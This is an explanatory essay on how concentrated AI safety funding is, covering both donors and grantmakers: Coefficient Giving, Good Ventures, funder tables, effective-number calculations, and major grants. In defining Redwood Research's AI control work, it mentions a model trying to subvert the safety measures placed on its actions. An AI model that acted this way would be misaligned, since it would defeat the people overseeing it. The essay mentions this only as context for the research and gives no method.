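# Donor concentration and grantmaker concentration in AI safety funding

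## Who pays and who decides in AI safety philanthropy

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing catastrophic harm, whether because people misuse it (to design a pathogen, say) or because people lose control of it. The work includes technical research, tests of what new models can do, policy, and courses and fellowships that bring people into the field. AI companies do some of this work, but the rest depends heavily on grants. According to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, by the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, most organisations on its job board get most of their money from grants, as does 80,000 Hours itself.

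Few of these organisations have much to sell. For example, governments and journalists use public data on AI progress, but companies often have little commercial reason to produce it, according to Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the largest funder in the field. Governments could pay for more of the work, and several have set up AI safety institutes, but those institutes have had trouble keeping staff, Coefficient's chief executive Alexander Berger told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Berger is not a neutral source on the need for philanthropy. Donors gave around $9 million to AI safety in 2017. Coefficient alone gave over $400 million in 2025 and, 80,000 Hours reports, plans to spend over $1 billion in 2026.

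A *donor* is a person or family whose wealth funds the grants, and *donor concentration* is the degree to which the money comes from few donors. A *grantmaker* is a person who investigates, recommends or approves grants, usually with someone else's money, and *decision concentration* is the degree to which few people decide where the money goes. A *funder* is an organisation between donors and projects that gives or directs grants, whether or not the money is its own. A field can be high in one kind of concentration and low in the other, because one staff can choose grants for many donors and one donor can delegate the choices to many people. Both kinds matter because they might affect *field diversity*, the range of research agendas, strategies and kinds of organisation that receive funding.

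### From the donor to the project

Redwood Research is a lab that works on AI control, meaning methods that keep a model's actions safe even if the model tries to subvert them. In September 2026, the head of Coefficient Giving's AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking announced in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that two grantmakers, Jake Mendel and Matt MacDermott, had recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. Mendel and MacDermott get the credit, but a grant like this requires decisions at several levels, and other people make most of them.

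A grantmaker can fund only what its donors will allow. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. Coefficient sometimes finds projects it considers outstanding that Good Ventures prefers not to fund. It gives the example of certain conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy. Donor preferences did not keep Coefficient from funding Redwood, which Smith reports received an earlier grant of $36 million in November 2025.

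Within those limits, Coefficient Giving's leaders and team heads set priorities. The leaders chose AI safety as a cause about a decade ago, when most people found it odd, and they and their team heads still make smaller choices like this, which can matter as much as decisions on individual applications. Coefficient admits that it was slow to act on the view that better AI models had raised the returns to technical safety research, and in 2025 it was still catching up. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director there, explains in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that Coefficient closed one of its open calls for proposals so that staff could spend more time creating new organisations. People with their own ideas lost a way to apply for funding, even though closing the call rejected no particular applicant.

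The next step is to find potential grants, which Muehlhauser says can start in three ways: a proposal arrives, often for the grantmaker to reshape; an existing grantee comes up for renewal; or the grantmaker spots a gap, thinks up an organisation to fill it and looks for a founder. The grantmaker then investigates, which typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time, according to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*. Investigations in AI safety involve less calculation than in some other causes. 80,000 Hours found from interviews that grantmakers rely mostly on rules of thumb, gut feeling, talks with peers and the record of similar grants. This leaves a lot of room for personal taste, and its influence is hard to see because projects that nobody thinks to look for never reach the people who approve grants.

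The investigator next writes up the case and recommends the grant to a manager and senior leaders. Since a reorganisation in spring 2026, a typical grant at Coefficient Giving needs active sign-off from only one person besides the main investigator, fewer than before. Coefficient Giving approved the first $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up to draw top mathematicians into AI safety 12 days after the first conversation.

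A separate legal body makes the final, formal decision. Coefficient Giving LLC, where the grantmakers work, generally doesn't pay grants itself. It sends recommendations to entities such as the Good Ventures Foundation or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which carry out due diligence and may refuse, but almost never do. Over 99.5% of the grants that Coefficient Giving had conditionally approved were paid, and most of the exceptions fell through because the grantee asked to cancel or postpone. The entities with the legal power to refuse grants are therefore not the ones that decide in practice.

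Donors can also be more directly involved in approving grants. When Open Philanthropy first described its procedure, every grant needed sign-off from both Tuna and Holden Karnofsky, then its executive director. By March 2017 it had a looser rule, which it called 50/40/10. For at least half of a program officer's grantmaking, Tuna and Karnofsky had to understand the case and agree with it. For up to another 40%, they only had to be able to imagine agreeing if they knew more. The last 10% could go ahead without either condition, subject to basic checks. Over ten years, the choice of a typical grant has moved from the donor to a pair of employees. But Tuna chairs the board that governs the LLC, and Moskovitz sits on it, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*.

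### Ten donors and one team, or one donor and ten judges

Counting donors or decision-makers in AI safety funding is misleading because they differ so much in size. Manifund, an online platform for public grant proposals, runs a database of AI safety grants called Trace. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that Trace held more than 800 funders by November 2026. A foundation with a billion dollars to give and a hobbyist with a thousand count equally toward that total.

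The *effective number* corrects for size. It is one divided by the sum of the squared shares:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Each s is one donor's share of all the money. The sum in the denominator is the chance that two dollars drawn at random come from the same donor. Competition authorities call this sum the Herfindahl–Hirschman index and use it to judge how concentrated a market is. Political scientists use N to count the parties in a parliament. With n equal donors, the squares add up to 1/n, so N equals n. If one donor gives 55% and five others give 9% each, the squares add up to 0.3025 + 5 × 0.0081 = 0.343, so N is 2.9, although there are six donors. If the largest donor gives a share s, N can't rise above 1/s², however many small donors join.

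The same formula works for deciders, with s as the share of the money that each one directs. Suppose a field has ten donors who each give $10 million a year and let one team pick all the grants. Each donor's share is 0.1, so the effective number of donors is 10, but the effective number of deciders is 1 because the team directs all the money.

If a single donor supplies the whole $100 million and ten independent *recommenders* each direct an equal share, the effective number of donors is 1 and the effective number of deciders is 10. Recommenders are part-time judges whose valuations guide how the donor's money is spent in a grant round.

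If ten donors each give $10 million through a single grantmaking team, projects lose only $10 million when one donor loses interest, but a researcher whose idea the team dislikes has nowhere else to apply. If one donor gives $100 million through ten independent grantmakers, the researcher needs to persuade only one of the ten, but projects lose the entire $100 million if the donor leaves. Suppose each grantmaker has a one-in-ten chance of liking an idea. A single team would fund it 10% of the time, while the chance that at least one of ten independent grantmakers would fund it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The same increase applies to bad ideas.

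The 65% figure depends on the ten recommenders being independent. If they read the same memos and defer to the same colleague, the figure drops back towards 10%, but the formula doesn't capture the change because it uses only shares of money. A donor's rule can have the same effect more directly. If the donor bars grants for lobbying, the recommenders' opinions on lobbying make no difference, and the field has a single decider on that question. An effective number of deciders therefore means little unless it's clear whether it counts the people who set the limits, pick the priorities, search for grantees, or sign off on grants.

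### The funders in 2025 and 2026

The table gives Manifund's figures as of 1 November 2026. Money is in millions of US dollars, and staff means full-time equivalents working on AI safety. Many entries are estimates. A dash means Manifund gives no figure.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | 75 | Mainly Tuna and Moskovitz |
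| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 3 | A nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | 18 | Wealthy donors it advises, and its own funds |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | 11 | A Swiss nonprofit that seeks no donations |
| Astralis Foundation | – | 100 | 12 | Over a dozen donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 35 | 64 | 10 | Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn; Moskovitz too in 2026 |
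| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | 2 | Tallinn, Moskovitz, other individuals, two funds |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | ~15 | 40 | 1 | Several donors |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | 2 | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | 1 | Coefficient Giving and others |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | – | ~10 | 2 | German investor Jan Beckers |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | 2 | Donors on its platform |
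| Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | 4 | 1 | Donations, and money left by the fund it replaced |

The 2025 column adds up to $566 million. Coefficient's share is 72%, and the effective number of funders is 1.85. The 2026 forecasts add up to $1,852 million, more than three times as much, with Coefficient's share falling to 54% and the effective number of funders rising to 3.0.

That rise depends heavily on a forecast of $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing to AI safety in 2025. In June 2026 the foundation was finalising more than $130 million of grants in this area, but by November it still hadn't published a list of them. Without the $250 million, Coefficient's share in 2026 is 62% and the effective number is 2.4. Longview's $200 million is also uncertain, because it comes from a target in hiring materials that Longview has since taken down. The effective number for 2025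 may be slightly too low because it leaves out Astralis, which raised and deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months. Counting $30 million of that in 2025 would raise the number to 2.0.

Unpublished grants are a bigger gap in the data. Manifund took Coefficient's 2025 figure from public grant lists, which omit some grants and add others months late. By the autumn, the lists showed $287 million for 2026, although Coefficient had committed $352 million to AI safety in August alone. Its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, was missing from the database, as was the Redwood money. The public record for AISTOF is even less complete. Trace itemises only 9% of its giving, and the $40 million forecast rests on private communications. For funders that don't report at all, Manifund fills in Trace's totals with what it calls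 best guesses. The 80,000 Hours guide assumes that grants that are never made public are a small share of the total. If so, the main problem is late publication, which mostly affects Coefficient's grants, so the 72% is more likely too low than too high.

Some dollars appear twice in the table because some funders give money to others that also make grants. Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety careers, $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot now makes small grants of its own. AISTOF sent $2.8 million through Manifund's platform in the first ten months of 2026, well over a third of all the money Manifund moved in that time. Manifund doesn't expect this double counting to change the big picture, and it is surely right about the totals, because the affected rows are small. But the double counting does make the smaller funders look more independent of the larger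 ones than they are.

The yearly figures also mix commitments with payments. Coefficient Giving counts commitments, which recently included $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress. In a year with large multi-year commitments, its funding looks larger than it would if it counted cash payments.

### Why a count of funders counts neither donors nor deciders

Even with perfect data, an effective number of 3.0 would count organisations rather than donors, and some donors fund several organisations. Moskovitz supplied $29 million of SFF's main 2026 round and tentatively planned to give about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, in addition to his giving through Coefficient. Tallinn put $34 million into the same SFF round and offered Lightcone Commons $10 million, on condition that others matched it.

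Other organisations draw on many donors, through two arrangements. In a *pooled fund*, several donors combine their money and one team decides how to spend it. Astralis runs one, with more than a dozen donors and none dominant. In *advised giving*, an *adviser* recommends what to fund, but each donor keeps their own money and decides on each recommendation. Longview does mostly this, and Coefficient does a growing amount of it. Coefficient directed over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, according to Berger (2026), *2025 Letter from the CEO*. Advised donors are legally separate decision-makers, but their independence in practice depends on how often they turn the advice down.

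Donor concentration can still be estimated fairly well. Muehlhauser expected about $1 billion for AI grants from Good Ventures in 2026, with other donors' money on top. With Moskovitz's $34 million through the two other funders included, one couple supplies about 56% of the money in the table. The effective number of donors is then about 2.9 if each remaining funder has a single donor of its own. It can't exceed 3.2 even if thousands of people supplied the rest, because the couple's share alone sets that limit. Better records of the smaller donors would therefore barely change the estimate of about three.

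The effective number of deciders is harder to estimate than that of funders. If Coefficient counts as one decider, the number for 2026 is 3.0, the same as for funders. But 43 of its staff work on AI-focused grant teams. If each of them independently directed an equal part of the $1 billion, and no other row were split, the number would be 22. The right figure lies between these extremes, because grantmakers at Coefficient have a good deal of freedom in whom they seek out but share a donor, a set of priorities and a small group of approvers. Knowing how often a senior colleague rejects or reshapes what an investigator wants to fund would narrow the range. The 99.5% approval rate doesn't help, since it covers only the legal step afterwards.

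The rows for SFF, Lightcone Commons and Manifund don't show another kind of decision-maker. SFF and Lightcone Commons rely on recommenders, whom Lightcone Commons calls evaluators. Manifund has *regrantors*, people with a budget to grant at their own discretion.

### How many people do the deciding

Julian Hazell worked for two and a half years as a grantmaker on Coefficient's AI governance team before leaving for Astralis. In March 2026 he estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. His estimate rose to 70 to 90 when he included programme leaders, advisers and people in related roles. Hazell said he had low confidence in the estimate, which had taken him 20 minutes.

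The staff column in the table adds up to 140. Most of the gap between this total and Hazell's estimate comes from definitions. Manifund was estimating how much labour each funder devotes to AI safety, so it added a share of the operations, communications and partnerships staff to the AI teams. This raised Coefficient's count from 43 AI grant staff to 75, and Longview's from 10 people in its AI programme to 18, about half of the organisation. Using the original 43 and 10 lowers the total to 100. Excluding SFF's ten employees, who organise the grant rounds while other people make the recommendations, lowers it to 90, the top of Hazell's wider range. The remaining difference could easily be support staff at the smaller funders, or people who joined between March and November.

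Dividing the 2026 forecasts by Hazell's narrow range gives $31 million to $62 million per grantmaker. This fits what Coefficient tells job applicants. Muehlhauser wrote in May 2026 that a new AI grantmaker there would probably move more than $30 million in the first year and might move more than $100 million. He also claimed that most of the money philanthropists hope to put into AI safety is waiting on a "tiny number" of advisers who can find and vet projects. He was recruiting at the time, so he probably exaggerated somewhat, but other major funders also told 80,000 Hours that staff capacity limits how much they give. If they are right, a new donor who relies on the existing grantmakers does not increase the number of people deciding where the money goes.

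Part-time judges are hard to include in any of these counts. Twelve recommenders took part in SFF's main 2026 round. Around 40 more people, whom SFF calls Speculators, can each approve fast grants from a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. Lightcone Commons had confirmed fifteen evaluators by November. That makes about 67 positions, though fewer people if some judge for more than one funder. The total is higher than Hazell's upper figure for full-time grantmakers, but Manifund's staff column leaves out almost all of these judges, since it lists SFF's ten organisers and two people for Lightcone Commons. SFF and Lightcone Commons together account for only 6% of the 2026 forecast. Splitting SFF's money equally among its twelve recommenders and Lightcone's among its fifteen evaluators, while counting every other funder as one decider, raises the effective number of deciders from 3.03 to 3.05.

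## Coefficient Giving: one staff serving a growing number of donors

Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the AI safety funding forecast for 2026, so the number of people who decide where the money goes depends mostly on how its staff work and whose money they direct. Tuna had hoped from the beginning that the staff would serve many donors. When she and Moskovitz began giving, they had no fixed idea of where their money should go. In an interview for Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* (2026), she recalled that most people advised them to follow their passions, which didn't help them much.

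The couple formed a partnership with GiveWell, a nonprofit that looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, instead of hiring staff for Good Ventures, which still has none. At first GiveWell recommended grants and Good Ventures usually made them, as Helen Toner, who then managed the grant process, explained in *Our Grantmaking So Far* (2016). The joint project started as GiveWell Labs, became Open Philanthropy, and took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

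Tuna says she always meant the research and recommendations to be "shared infrastructure" for any donor with similar principles. It takes years to learn a field well enough to fund it, but a team that has done so can advise a second donor at little extra cost. A donor who builds a separate foundation pays for the same learning again, which Tuna thinks puts many people off. But a separate foundation would also form its own view of the field, and a donor who relies on the first team's research saves money by giving up that independent view.

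For about a decade, serving other donors was mostly a plan. The staff spent the early years learning to give away one couple's money, and had capacity for other donors only as the couple neared their target pace of giving.

### How the AI teams find and approve grants

Coefficient's president, Emily Oehlsen, oversees its work on global catastrophic risks, which includes AI. One team makes grants for technical AI safety and another for AI governance and policy. Berger wrote in March 2026 that Claire Zabel was building a third group to prepare in case extremely capable AI arrives soon.

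The technical team is fairly new. Peter Favaloro, who was setting it up, acknowledged that a shortage of grantmakers had held back technical grants for a year or two. He was replying to a critic who guessed that Open Philanthropy had about one person working on these grants full-time. The new team published a call for proposals in early 2025, and technical giving rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. Favaloro added that his colleagues had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding when they looked for what they were missing, so more staff may not have been enough without the public call.

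Staff also look for people to start new projects. Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* lists gaps where funders get few promising applications, such as policy work in neglected countries and better model specifications (documents that set out how an AI model should behave). In 2026 the organisation made this search a public call for founders, named *Project Tailwind*. This kind of grantmaking can widen the field, since nobody else had proposed the work. It also gives staff more influence than they have over an ordinary application, because they choose the problem before anyone applies.

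Berger warns of a trap in which funders think they have all the answers and treat grantees "almost like subcontractors". He sees Coefficient's older practice of funding whatever met its cost-effectiveness bar, regardless of whose idea it was, as a protection against this. He still wants more staff-led grantmaking, because some of the best grants began with staff recruiting a founder.

Once a grantmaker has a candidate grant, they usually write a short note to a manager or another senior colleague, who must agree before the full investigation begins. Coefficient Giving calls this stage Strong Interest. It saves applicants from spending weeks on a proposal that has little chance, but an idea can be rejected after two people have read a brief summary. Staff often skip the stage for proposals from open calls and for renewals of about the same size. Some senior staff also have a small "discretionary"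 budget they can spend without the standard approval.

Complex or multi-year grants usually take four to six months to investigate. The approvers then tend to decide within a week or two, and sometimes ask for changes, such as a narrower focus or money for another hire. In 2024 the median time from approval to payment was 22 days for US nonprofits outside the university system and 76 days for universities abroad.

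The technical team shortened the approval process for its 2025 call, and other teams were considering something similar when Berger wrote in March 2026. The reorganisation that spring cut the number of sign-offs. A decade earlier, Toner had argued for having few approvers, because a few well-informed people can back a risky idea on evidence that would be hard to explain to a larger group. She hoped that senior staff would eventually only spot-check a claim or two. On that model, a grantmaker who has earned trust decides almost independently, at least within the priorities that the leadership has set.

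### Advising more than 20 donors

More than $200 million came from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, more than double the amount of the year before. That total covers all causes, from malaria to farm animals, and Berger doesn't say how much went to AI. The closest figure is from late 2024, when staff estimated that in the previous year they had helped move tens of millions of dollars of outside money to groups working on catastrophic risks, including biological ones.

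Even across all causes, Good Ventures still gives far more than the other donors combined. Berger's rounded figures imply that the others supplied about 15% of the total in 2024 and 20% in 2025. Total giving grew by at least a third of a billion dollars, and roughly two-thirds of the growth came from Good Ventures.

Good Ventures' share may well rise again. Coefficient has committed $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026 and another $3.5 billion for the two years after. Otis Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, attributes the faster pace mainly to Tuna and Moskovitz's wish to spend sooner. If Good Ventures supplies most of the $1 billion for GiveWell in 2026 and a similar amount for AI, the other donors would together have to give about $500 million to keep their share at 20%.

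Coefficient Giving runs pooled funds in other causes, one for reducing lead poisoning and another for economic growth in rich countries. In September 2026 it announced a third, to help poorer countries adjust to falling health aid, with money from Good Ventures, the Livelihood Impact Fund and a private donor.

For AI, by contrast, Coefficient Giving wrote in October 2025 that it typically advised other donors on their independent giving instead of creating central pooled funds. Its partnerships team, which grew from two people to ten during 2025, was advising over 20 individual donors who gave significant amounts to AI safety. Anyone planning to give at least $250,000 a year could ask for a quarterly or annual portfolio of suggested grants suited to their interests. The team also offered to help donors judge opportunities they had found themselves. Donors who preferred a pooled fund could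 get an introduction to AISTOF or Longview, which are separate organisations.

The arrangement probably still holds. The pooled funds Tuna named in her 2026 interview and the one from September are all for other causes. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (May 2026), Muehlhauser likewise described dozens of philanthropists as dependent on advisers. This evidence doesn't rule out a change, and Coefficient Giving, which already runs pooled funds for lead and health aid, could open one for AI quickly.

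The preference for advice is partly political. A think tank that lobbies in Brussels is more credible if it has identifiable European donors than if its money comes from a pool managed in San Francisco. Coefficient also claims that it can usually offer outside donors AI safety grants that are two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spends on AI safety. Some of these are grants that Good Ventures prefers not to make, and others are to groups that need a wider mix of funders. The multiple is the staff's own estimate, so a donor who relies on it is trusting their judgement about both the grant and the comparison.

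### When more donors mean fewer deciders

New donors make funding less concentrated, but can make decisions more concentrated if they all use the same adviser. Suppose a field receives $100 million a year. One large donor gives $60 million through a single staff, and four smaller donors give $10 million each and choose their own grants. Then four more donors start giving $10 million each, all on the advice of the large donor's staff. The large donor's share of the money falls from 60% to about 43%, but the share guided by its staff rises from 60% to about 71%.

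| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total given | $100 million | $140 million |
| Largest donor's share | 60% | 43% |
| Effective number of donors | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Share of money the staff directs | 60% | 71% |
| Effective number of deciders | 2.5 | 1.9 |

The money now comes from a wider base of donors, but projects have fewer independent places to apply relative to the amount of money involved. If the four new donors had chosen their own grants, the effective number of deciders would have risen to 4.5 along with the number of donors.

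A grantmaking staff gains influence when it directs a larger share of new money than of existing money, and loses influence when it directs a smaller share. By this measure, Coefficient is losing influence. Manifund's figures show AI safety giving growing by $1,286 million between 2025 and 2026, with Coefficient accounting for $591 million of the growth, or 46%. Because that is below the 72% share of all giving it had in 2025, its overall share falls to 54%. If the uncertain OpenAI Foundation forecast is left out, Coefficient accounts for 57% of the growth, which is still too low to keep its overall share from falling.

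These figures may miss grants that advised donors make directly, but probably not enough to change the result. To have kept its 72% share, Coefficient would have to be directing about $1.2 billion of unrecorded money in 2026, more than its entire recorded total. The next few years are more uncertain. Muehlhauser expects philanthropists to try to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance, and Coefficient's influence would start to grow again if it directed more than 54% of that money.

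### Whether donors who can say no count as separate deciders

In late 2024, Coefficient's staff reported that the outside donors they advised on catastrophic risks turned down most of their recommendations, unlike the four newcomers in the example, who approve everything the staff suggest. Each outside donor had their own preferences and restrictions, and Good Ventures was among the most flexible donors. On this evidence, advised donors are certainly deciders of some kind.

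But the donors choose from a list that Coefficient's staff have drawn up. Suppose the staff recommend one idea in ten, and each donor funds 40% of what they recommend. With one donor, an idea has a 4% chance of being funded. With five donors who judge independently, a recommended idea has a 92% chance of being funded by at least one of them (1 − 0.6⁵), so the overall chance for an idea rises to 9.2%. Adding more donors can bring that closer to 10% but not above it, because the other nine ideas never reach them. Extra donors therefore help projects that Coefficient's staff like and Good Ventures won't fund, but not projects that the staff have passed over, unless the donors hear about those some other way.

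Some donors hear of projects in other ways, and the partnerships team will look into projects that donors find themselves. But the common routes tend to run through the same few people. The grant-listing site Granted AI carries a Coefficient call for proposals in which applicants can agree to have their materials passed to other potential funders. This saves them from writing many applications, and Coefficient's staff read the proposal first. Forethought, a research group that studies how society should prepare for advanced AI, told prospective supporters that Coefficient and Longview had both evaluated and endorsed it and were pitching it to their donors. A group with two such endorsements may end up with a dozen donors that it would otherwise have had to find and persuade itself.

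An adviser can also change what a donor wants. For most of her time in philanthropy, Tuna cared most about global health and didn't fully share her colleagues' urgency about AI. She says she came to share it by watching the evidence accumulate and by "trusting the colleagues who were closest to it". They may have been right, but a donor who has learned the field from one staff will tend to share its blind spots, so her approval is weaker evidence that a grant is good than an outsider's would be.

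Another reply is that Coefficient isn't a single decider. Its AI staff disagree about which grants are good enough, and they have never settled a recommendation by majority vote, so a grantmaker with an unpopular view needs to convince only one approver. According to Berger, the organisation has no single theory of how to make AI go well, and it has funded hundreds of people who dispute major premises of its work. The grants continued even though Berger doubted for years that the AI work was as important or as tractable as his colleagues thought.

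All of this makes it wrong to count the staff as one person, but the history of technical safety funding suggests that it would also be wrong to count the teams as separate funders. The teams divide the subject among themselves, so a researcher can't take a technical proposal to the governance team for a second opinion. When a shortage of technical grantmakers held that area back, no other team made up the difference. Internal disagreement ought to have helped in a case like this, but the help came from a different organisation, AISTOF. Coefficient Giving says it is glad that AISTOF was already funding technical work independently before Coefficient's own team scaled up. This is only one episode, and Coefficient's larger budget for the area arrived a year or so later.

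### Keeping Good Ventures below half of a budget

Many of Coefficient's top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single source, such as Good Ventures. This limit protects a group if the donor leaves, and it makes it harder for opponents to dismiss a policy group as one billionaire's project. Coefficient accepts these limits and has occasionally offered a formal one-to-one match to encourage a grantee to find other donors.

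A limit of this kind can work as an unannounced match. If Good Ventures may supply at most a fraction c of a budget, each outside dollar lets it give up to c / (1 − c) dollars more. That is $1 at a limit of 50% and about 67 cents at 40%. Suppose a group could use $10 million, has raised $3 million elsewhere, and won't let Good Ventures supply more than half its budget. Good Ventures can add $3 million, for a total of $6 million. If another outside donor gives $1 million, Good Ventures can also give $1 million more, bringing the total to $8 million. The effect stops once outside donors have given $5 million, because Good Ventures can then fill the rest of the budget, and there is no effect if Good Ventures didn't want to give more than the limit allowed.

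Conversely, if an outside donor withdraws $1 million, the group can lose $2 million. This gives small donors considerable power over groups that keep to a ratio, and a group whose work appeals to few outsiders might get less from Good Ventures than the staff think it deserves. That could narrow the field slightly towards work that is easy to explain to newcomers.

The limit can greatly reduce a grantee's donor concentration. A group that depends wholly on Good Ventures has an effective number of donors of 1. If Good Ventures gives half and five others give a tenth each, the number is 3.3. Concentration across the whole field may not change, since Good Ventures can spend the money it holds back on another group. Its share of the field's funding falls only if the limit brings in donors who would otherwise not have funded AI safety.

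The ratio also doesn't guarantee any change in who decides where the money goes. If the five other donors all gave on Coefficient's advice, the group would have six donors, but every dollar would still have followed one staff's recommendation. The match makes this more likely, because it gives the partnerships team a good reason to steer its donors towards groups where their money brings in more from Good Ventures. A grantee that wants independent judges as well as independent money would have to ask each donor who advised them.

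*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes something closer to that. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does technical safety research, won the commitments in 2025. Its main supporters include Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF, which choose grants in quite different ways. They also include the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which Coefficient has funded, so these funders aren't fully independent. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both have much of their wealth tied to AI. If so, a crash in AI valuations would shrink both fortunes at once, and a grantee that had split its budget between them would have less protection than the ratio suggests.

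### One decision worth $160 million

By contrast, Resolution, a nonprofit founded in June 2026, started with Coefficient as its only funder. It announced Coefficient's $160 million commitment in July, as Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) reported. Resolution works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and aims to have AI models do part of the theoretical research.

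The sum is slightly more than the technical team gave in all of 2025, when it made more than 200 grants averaging under $800,000. Only three funders in Manifund's table, including Coefficient, expect to give more than $160 million to AI safety in 2026. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the research needs. The base alone is more than Astralis or Macroscopic expects to give to the whole field this year.

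The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation, whereas Coefficient says complex grants usually take four to six months. A consortium of ten funders could hardly have moved as fast. Each would have wanted its own investigation, and a new organisation with no results to show might have waited a year for the last of them to agree. Toner's argument for having few decision-makers is most persuasive in cases like this. If very capable AI is only a few years away, as Resolution thinks it may be, a delay of months matters a great deal.

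The drawback is that one organisation's view of alignment research now has far more influence than any rival view. A grant this large may have needed more than the usual two people to agree, but they all worked for the same organisation and shared its priorities. Resolution also pays well above nonprofit and academic norms and is hiring theorists and engineers quickly, so it will probably draw some of them away from smaller groups with other ideas. A researcher who thinks the approach is mistaken can still apply to Coefficient, but would be asking the staff to fund work that contradicts the reasoning behind their largest technical grant.

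The grant does give a few more people a say in what gets funded. Its base includes a small budget for Resolution to pass on to alignment researchers elsewhere and to shared services that the field relies on. Coefficient delegates much more in global health, where it is giving GiveWell $2 billion for malaria grants that GiveWell will choose and make itself. Berger sees a place for such delegation when there is a distinctive case for it, but doubts that moving grantmakers from Coefficient's payroll to a grantee's saves much effort. But efficiency is the wrong test for field diversity, because a grantmaker who answers to a different boss might fund a proposal that Coefficient's staff turned down.

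## Good Ventures: a donor's limits on what its grantmakers may fund

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it was leaving a handful of "sub-causes" and would not enter new causes in the near term. It wrote that it had made the decision itself, without the staff of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and that it was very likely giving up significant opportunities to do good. It added that the decision was not a judgement on the value of the grantees' work.

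The cuts came to less than 5% of Good Ventures' annual giving and less than 10% of its giving in any one focus area. Good Ventures funded $575 million of Open Philanthropy's recommendations in 2023, so 5% would be about $29 million a year across all causes. That is small for the donor, but some grantees had little other funding. The Shrimp Welfare Project, for example, got 80–90% of its funding from Open Philanthropy.

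Neither organisation published a list of what it was dropping. Berger gave one example of work his staff had wanted to explore but Good Ventures would not fund: research on digital minds, meaning whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally. Grantees gave more examples in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* (2024). The research group Rethink Priorities lost support for its work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals, and believed it had also lost significant money for digital minds. Leaf, which runs programmes for teenagers, reported a new rule against community-building grants aimed at high-school students. Its head attributed this to Open Philanthropy, so even a grantee that had lost money could be unsure whether the donor or the staff had made the rule.

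### Why Moskovitz wanted fewer grants to answer for

Good Ventures' official explanation was that its leaders had taken on too much. Moskovitz said much more in the discussion of *An update from Good Ventures* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to work out how to do the most good. He has since deleted his account, and his comments now appear as anonymous, but replies and later quotations identify most of them as his.

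Moskovitz wrote that he was running short of energy, attention and political influence, all of which he considered "more finite than capital". A donor who is short of attention should consider how much good a grant does relative to the worry it causes, as well as how much it does per dollar. A $300,000 grant that takes an afternoon to defend can then be a worse choice than a $30 million grant that takes as long to defend, even if the small grant does several times as much good per dollar. This helps to explain why the cuts fell on small, unusual areas. His own example was insect welfare. It cost little, but he had thought about it for a long time without being convinced, and the number of areas like it kept growing.

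The donor wrote that he had disagreed with the results of grants too often to trust by default, and that he didn't sufficiently trust Open Philanthropy's judgement either. He had first tried to deal with problem grants one at a time, but found that he couldn't predict well enough, when a grant was made, how it would turn out.

Moskovitz had also once suggested endowing an independent organisation to make the more unusual grants. The staff told him that critics would still hold him responsible, and he came to agree. In 2019 Good Ventures had funded unrelated work by a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney in San Francisco. Many people in the city blamed Moskovitz for Boudin, although he had not voted for him.

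Some months before the announcement, Berger had written that Tuna and Moskovitz were becoming more involved, and that some decisions staff would recently have made alone would now reflect the donors' input. After years of handing over the choice of individual grants, the donors took back some control in 2024 over which kinds of grant the staff could choose from.

### An exit from areas or a blacklist of organisations

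Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong, a web forum at the centre of what its members call the rationality community. People discussed the dangers of AI there long before most researchers did. Lightcone lost its funding, and Habryka became the most persistent critic of the change.

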